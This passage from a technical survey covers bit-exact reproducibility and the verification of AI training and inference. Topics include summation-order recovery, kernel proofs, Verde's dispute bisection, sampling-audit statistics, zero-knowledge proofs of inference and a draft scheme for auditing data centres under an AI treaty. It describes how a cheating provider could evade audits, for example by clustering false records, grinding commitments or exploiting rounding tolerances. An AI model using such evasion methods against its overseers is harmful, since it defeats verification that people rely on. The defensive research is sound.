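A sum of 32 numbers can be bracketed in about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ ways, so guessing the bracketing is infeasible. Testing every pair of terms in a sum of 4,096 would take about 8.4 million runs. FPRev skips pairs whose result follows from earlier ones, and in the best case needs about as many runs as there are terms.

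FPRev can also recognise matrix units. If a unit adds eight products at once, M and −M cancel within the group, but the other six terms are lost because they fall outside the unit's window. Every pair of positions in the group therefore gives a subtree size of eight, and FPRev draws the group as one node with eight branches.

Xie, Gao and colleagues tested three CPUs and three GPUs. NumPy's sum function added numbers in the same order on all the CPUs, and PyTorch's did so on all the GPUs. For 32 numbers, NumPy keeps eight running totals and then adds them in pairs. Matrix products and other operations that rely on Intel's, NVIDIA's or the open-source OpenBLAS libraries used different orders on different machines.

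The method assumes that the order doesn't depend on chance or on the values of the inputs. It also can't show whether a kernel uses FMA, because every product in the test is exact. A developer who adopts the recovered tree still has to determine the rounding steps separately.

### What proof adds

Unlike a test, a proof covers every input that meets its assumptions. *Vosti* (2026) proves batch invariance for kernels. It uses Z3, an automatic theorem prover, to check that a token goes through the same operations, in the same order and on equal values, whether it is processed alone or in a batch. A separate proof covers the engine that calls the kernels, but it assumes the kernels are batch-invariant, and the translation between the two proofs remains unproved.

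Yang and colleagues built two checkers that compare compiled kernels, one for NVIDIA's instructions and one for AMD's. The checkers are designed never to report two kernels as equal if their output bits can differ, but they may fail to identify kernels that are equal. They sorted reduction and normalisation kernels into up to 2.5 times as many groups as necessary. They also don't cover the last step, in which the manufacturer's software turns these instructions into machine code.

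Proofs about matrix units need a logical model of the hardware. Valpey et al. wrote the rules of NVIDIA's tensor cores as formulas, so that a solver can search for inputs that violate a given property. An error in the model can make a proof's conclusion wrong. For 16-bit inputs, Yang and colleagues assume that an instruction adds all its products exactly and rounds once, but Khattak and Mikaitis found that the H100 cuts off digits beyond a fixed window. The assumption is harmless when two kernels send the same numbers to the same instructions, but it could lead to a false proof that two different chips give equal results.

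TorchLean, a library for the proof language Lean, offers a weaker guarantee for sums. Its *NN.Floats.IEEEExec.Reductions* module proves nearly the same worst-case limit as TAO's for n float32 numbers added in any order, with (1 + u)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 in place of n · u. For 4,096 numbers whose magnitudes add up to 1,000, every order gives a result within about 0.24 of the exact sum, but two orders can still return different bits. The theorem excludes infinities and NaNs, and the corresponding one for dot products assumes separate multiplication and addition instead of FMA. The limit can justify a tolerance, but a canonical form needs a proof that both implementations use the same tree and rounding steps.

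*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) checks the computation graph, rather than the bits, to prove that a plan for training a model on many chips computes the same function as the original single-device model. Verifying plans for Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion took up to half a day. The method can find bugs such as a missing all-reduce or a matrix divided in the wrong place. Developers had fixed or reported 25 to 28 such bugs in each of three training systems.

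TrainVerify's proof uses real numbers, so a plan that adds four partial sums and one that adds eight can both pass. The proof can therefore show that a canonical graph computes the intended function, but the order of summation needs a separate check.

### Agreement between different makers' chips

GeulPU provides some of the most detailed evidence that GPUs from different makers can produce identical results. In exact mode, three NVIDIA cards (an RTX 3080 Ti, a 4070 Ti and a 5070) and an AMD RX 9060 XT returned identical logits at all 82,673 steps of a test. Most of the arithmetic was in integers, which are the easiest to reproduce exactly. But the engine also combines blocks and computes exponentials and RMSNorm in float32, so the test shows that a fixed sequence of ordinary floating-point operations can give the same bits on both makers' chips.

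Most of the other evidence, including the matching hashes from ARM and x86-64 processors, comes from integer engines. For floating-point inference, Gensyn's manual guarantees agreement between NVIDIA's GPUs, Apple's chips and CPUs but gives no counts of matching runs. The detailed tests of ReproFuse covered only NVIDIA's GPUs.

GeulPU used four consumer cards and computed its matrix products with integer instructions, so its result can't be extended to the floating-point matrix units in data centres, whose rounding rules differ between NVIDIA and AMD. *Same Model, Different People* found that on AMD's MI350X, an FP8 result can depend on the other records in the batch. A test that compares this chip with another maker's must use the same batch on both, because a batch effect may otherwise look like a difference between the chips.

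## Comparing independent re-runs and settling disagreements

When two machines follow the same canonical form, an auditor can check one against the other by comparing two hashes. For example, the weights of Llama-8B take up 32 GB in float32, but their SHA-256 hash is only 32 bytes.

The provider has to publish its hash before it learns which results the auditor will check. Otherwise it could do the work honestly only for those results. Publishing the hash early is called a commitment, and it binds the provider to the data without revealing the data. If the data are easy to guess, such as a one-word answer, the provider adds random digits before hashing so that nobody can find the answer by hashing guesses.

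### One hash for a whole computation

A model produces far too many intermediate numbers to store for every request. Cankaya suggests that the provider keep only the hash of one late tensor (an array of numbers), such as the last layer's output for the last token of a long text. This tensor depends on every layer and, through attention, on all the earlier tokens, so almost any change to the weights, the prompt or the arithmetic alters its bits.

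A matching hash shows that the model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. The logits for earlier tokens affect the last tensor only through the tokens that the provider reports, so the auditor must also check that each token follows from its logits under the agreed sampling rule.

Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* explains that both checks need only one prefill pass over the finished text. But the provider generated the tokens one at a time, in decode, so the hashes match only if the canonical form gives the same bits in prefill and decode.

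A provider can commit to many results at once with a Merkle tree. With four results, the provider hashes each one to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, then hashes h₁ with h₂ and h₃ with h₄, and hashes those two values together to get the root. Publishing the root commits the provider to all four results. To prove later that h₃ was among them, the provider shows h₄ and the combined hash of h₁ and h₂, from which anyone can recompute the root. For a million results, such a proof takes 20 hashes.

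### How Verde finds the disputed operation

Suppose two providers train the same model for 8,000 steps from the same weights and data, but report different final hashes. The hashes don't show where the two computations diverged. In Verde, a scheme by Arun and colleagues, the providers help a referee find that point.

1. During training, each provider saved a checkpoint every 400 steps, 20 in all. Both now send the referee the hashes of these checkpoints. The hashes agree at step 4,800 and differ at step 5,200.
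2. Both providers re-run those 400 steps and hash their state every 20 steps. The hashes agree at step 5,000 and differ at step 5,020.
3. They re-run those 20 steps and hash their state after each one. The first difference appears at step 5,007.
4. They re-run step 5,007 and send a hash for every operation in it. The referee picks the first operation for which the hashes differ.

Each provider has repeated 400 + 20 + 1 = 421 steps, or 5.3% of the training run. With N checkpoints at each level, the repeated share is 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + …, which stays below 6% for N = 20 and below 1.1% for N = 100. But more checkpoints take more storage, from a few hundred gigabytes for 20 checkpoints of Llama-8B's weights to a few terabytes for 100.

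Each operation's hash covers a record of its type, its settings, its connections to other operations, and the hashes of its input and output tensors. A checkpoint's hash is the root of a Merkle tree built from all the records of the preceding step. The referee can therefore recompute the root from the list in step 4, and a provider can't swap in a different list at that point.

Both providers then reveal their records for the disputed operation. How the referee decides depends on what differs:

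- **The graph.** If the providers ran different operations or connected them differently, the referee checks which record matches the model that the client specified.
- **An input.** If the input comes from the last checkpoint on which both providers agreed, only the honest one can produce a Merkle proof for its hash. If it comes from an earlier operation, both providers have already agreed on that operation's record, which contains the correct hash.
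- **An output.** The referee obtains the inputs from the providers and recomputes the operation.

The referee does arithmetic only when an output differs, and then only for one operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. A referee with even less capacity can ask the providers to break the operation into smaller ones and continue the search.

### One honest provider is enough

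A majority vote among providers works only if most of them are honest. Verde guarantees the right result if at least one provider is honest, because an honest provider wins every dispute. If providers return more than two different answers, the referee can settle the disputes between them in pairs.

If every provider cheats, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the remaining provider's wrong result. If they all agree on the same wrong result, no dispute arises. Arun and colleagues therefore want a large pool of providers who are unlikely to collude or to suffer the same fault, such as one in a data centre they all rent from.

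The client has to pay for the work at least twice. To reduce this cost, Gensyn suggests that one provider do the training and another re-run one randomly chosen interval between checkpoints. If there are 20 intervals and the first provider falsifies one, the chance of detection is only 5%. Cheating is therefore profitable on average unless the penalty is more than 19 times the gain.

### What a single different bit does

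Verde assumes that the referee and all honest providers get identical bits. Suppose instead that they use ordinary kernels. Provider A is honest and has an H100. Provider B has an A100 and starts cheating at step 5,000. Their hashes already differ after step 1 because the two chips round differently, so the search ends at the first operation where their results differ. If the referee also has an A100, it reproduces B's output for that operation and rules against A without checking step 5,000.

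Fixing most of the operations isn't enough. With ReproFuse, which leaves attention to existing software, the search could end at the first attention layer. A tolerance for each operation, as in TAO, avoids this problem but has the difficulties described earlier. The referee must also use the canonical form, because its recomputation decides the dispute.

### Auditing a random sample

An auditor who can't re-run everything can check a random sample. If a share p of the provider's records is false and the auditor checks k records chosen independently, the chance of finding at least one false record is

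P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 0.1% false records and 3,200 samples, P is 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96%. The total number of records doesn't matter as long as it is much larger than the sample.

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63% |
| 3,200 | nearly 100% | 96% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 99.995% |

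A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and token. With 100 billion parameters and 6,000 tokens per sequence, Cankaya's daily check of 3,200 sequences, mentioned earlier, therefore needs

2 · 10¹¹ · 3,200 · 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

This is about a hundred-thousandth of the daily computation that Cankaya estimates for OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many providers' models. With a canonical form, the auditor can use GPUs instead of emulating them on server processors. The ordinary cores of two or three A100s, running at their peak rate, could do this arithmetic in a day, although a model of this size would need more cards to hold its weights.

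The 96% chance of detection depends on how the auditor chooses the records. Cankaya's 3,200 sequences come from 50 batches of 64. If a cheat concentrates its false records so that 0.1% of batches are entirely false, the sample contains only 50 independent checks and the chance of detection falls to 5%. The auditor should therefore draw single sequences from the whole log. Batch invariance makes this easy because each sequence can be re-run without the rest of its batch.

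Sampling also works poorly against rare violations. A fleet of 200,000 GPUs might serve 17 billion requests a day, so a 0.1% violation rate would mean 17 million false requests. If only 1,000 were false, 3,200 samples would have about a 0.02% chance of including one. Random audits can deter an operator who needs to cheat on a large scale, but they're unlikely to catch a single important secret run.

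### Proofs instead of re-runs

An auditor needs the weights and the inputs to re-run a computation. A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider show that a committed model produced a certain output without revealing the weights or the inputs. The provider does the extra work of generating the proof, which anyone can then check.

Such proofs rely on random tests that take much less work than the original computation. For example, suppose a prover claims that C = A · B, where A and B are matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. Recomputing C takes about 69 billion multiplications, but the verifier can instead choose a random list r of 4,096 numbers and compare C · r with A · (B · r), which takes about 50 million. If any entry of C is wrong, the two results almost certainly differ.

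The test works only in exact arithmetic. If a chip has rounded the entries of C, the two results will usually differ even if the provider is honest. Practical proof systems use more elaborate tests, but they also work with exact whole numbers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) found that all the provers it measured first convert the model to integers or fixed-point numbers.

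A proof therefore needs its own canonical form, in which the inputs determine every rounding, tie and random draw. Solberg also proves limits on the size of every intermediate value, a requirement that ordinary integer programs don't have. The prover Sable calculates modulo the prime 2,130,706,433, so it treats two numbers as equal if they differ by a multiple of this prime. The limits rule out such false matches, which a cheat could otherwise exploit.

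The provider also has to use the same integer model to answer requests, because the bfloat16 original often chooses different tokens.

### What proofs cost now

In 2025, Arun and colleagues wrote that producing a proof took at least 10,000 times as many resources as the computation itself. That overhead has since fallen sharply. The table gives the speeds reported by Xia and colleagues and by Solberg, converted to tokens per second.

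| Prover | Model | Hardware | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | one A100 | 2.6 |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | CPU server | 2.9 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | one RTX PRO 6000 | 44 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | one H100 | 53 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 16 billion active parameters | one H100 | 111 |

The provers differ in how much they prove and how well they hide the weights. Sable covers every generated token, including random sampling and the point where the text stops. By default, Anthropic's FlashProve proves only one greedily chosen token after a 1,024-token passage. But FlashProve hides the weights, while each Sable proof leaks a little information about them. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model, so Sable suits only models with public weights.

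Proving still takes much longer than running the model. Xia and colleagues measured it at 41 to 50 times as long for Sable and 249 to 341 times as long for zkLLM. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts the factor for FlashProve at 71 to 93, compared with prefill on a fast server. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents, so 3,200 of them would keep four GPUs busy for most of a day and cost about $205. That is affordable for an audit, but proving every request would multiply a provider's computing costs.

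Proofs can also use sampling. *Seal, Then Sample* proves only some of a model's layers, and its experiments include one run with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. If a formula derives the sample from the provider's commitment, the provider can keep making harmless changes to the commitment until the sample misses the false parts. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ such attempts. If half the computation is false, 105 samples all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so the chance that any of 2⁶⁴ attempts succeeds is only 2⁻⁴¹.

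*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that gives up some certainty for speed. In its tests with Llama-2-7B, zkLLM needed 388 seconds for a proof, while the lighter method committed to all intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and then revealed only a few. Its guarantee is weaker than a cryptographic one because it assumes that the activations of different models can be told apart.

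### Can a proof cover the GPU's own arithmetic?

In Song's system, the server runs its usual floating-point software instead of an integer model, and the proof shows that a random sample of steps lies within published rounding limits. This tolerance again gives a dishonest provider room to cheat. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation in every response and still pass.

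In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose to prove the bfloat16 and float32 operations that the GPUs actually carried out during training. The trainer would commit to intermediate results at every step. If a step is challenged, the trainer would repeat it and prove that randomly chosen results are correct. They expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months.

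Their design requires training to be repeatable bit for bit. In their tests with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s, this slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2%. Repeatability is harder when each layer is split across several GPUs, because deterministic settings for the necessary all-reduce operations cut communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%. They propose writing a special kernel for this case.

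### Checking an agreement between rival states

Under an international agreement on AI, each side may distrust the other's chips. Cankaya's 2026 working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way to audit a data centre despite this. Cankaya wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

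Devices on the network cables would hash all data going in and out of the AI servers. Only the hashes would leave the building, and the operator would keep the data. The inspectors could later pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to load the matching data into an isolated room inside the data centre, where at least three machines would re-run the computation. The operator would trust one machine, the inspectors another, and a third party the third. The room would release a verdict only if all the machines agreed.

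Re-running a large model quickly requires modern AI chips, which neither side can fully inspect. Each party would therefore pair a fast, untrusted chip with a small, simple computer that it trusts. The trusted computer would send the inputs to the chip and compare the result with the output the operator claimed. The chip would never receive the claimed output, so it couldn't just copy it.

The machines should have different hardware and share as little software as possible, to avoid common weaknesses, but they must still return the same bits. Cankaya's plan relies on recorded conditions and, where necessary, emulation, so each party would need a correct emulator for the operator's chips and libraries. With a canonical form, each party could instead write its own program from a public specification. Cankaya's second option, zero-knowledge proofs, would make the isolated room unnecessary.

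A mismatch wouldn't prove that the operator had cheated. The operator might have recorded the wrong software version, or a cosmic ray might have flipped a bit. The agreement could collapse if inspectors treated every fault as a violation, but they couldn't accept every excuse without losing the deterrent against cheating. The draft calls for tests to find common false alarms and an agreed procedure for investigating other mismatches. It leaves the details of that procedure open, and nobody has yet built the whole system.

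### What a match cannot confirm

A match confirms that the declared computation on the declared inputs gives the declared output, but not that the output is true. Gensyn compares a match to a signature on a cheque, which shows who signed but not whether the account holds any money. If the output contains a made-up fact, an honest re-run will reproduce it.

A match also doesn't rule out undeclared work by the operator. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a trainer who produces all the commitments could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place on the declared machines. They therefore want an independent device to record the traffic between the servers. Cankaya also suggests filling the servers' memory with random data and asking for parts of it at short notice. A server that answers in time has little free memory for hidden work.

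Results from outside tools need separate evidence because a re-run doesn't check them. The application has to record and replay them, as Gensyn requires, so an operator could forge a recorded web page and still get a match. To detect this, the auditor would need an independent copy of the page, such as a record from the network devices or a response signed by the search company.
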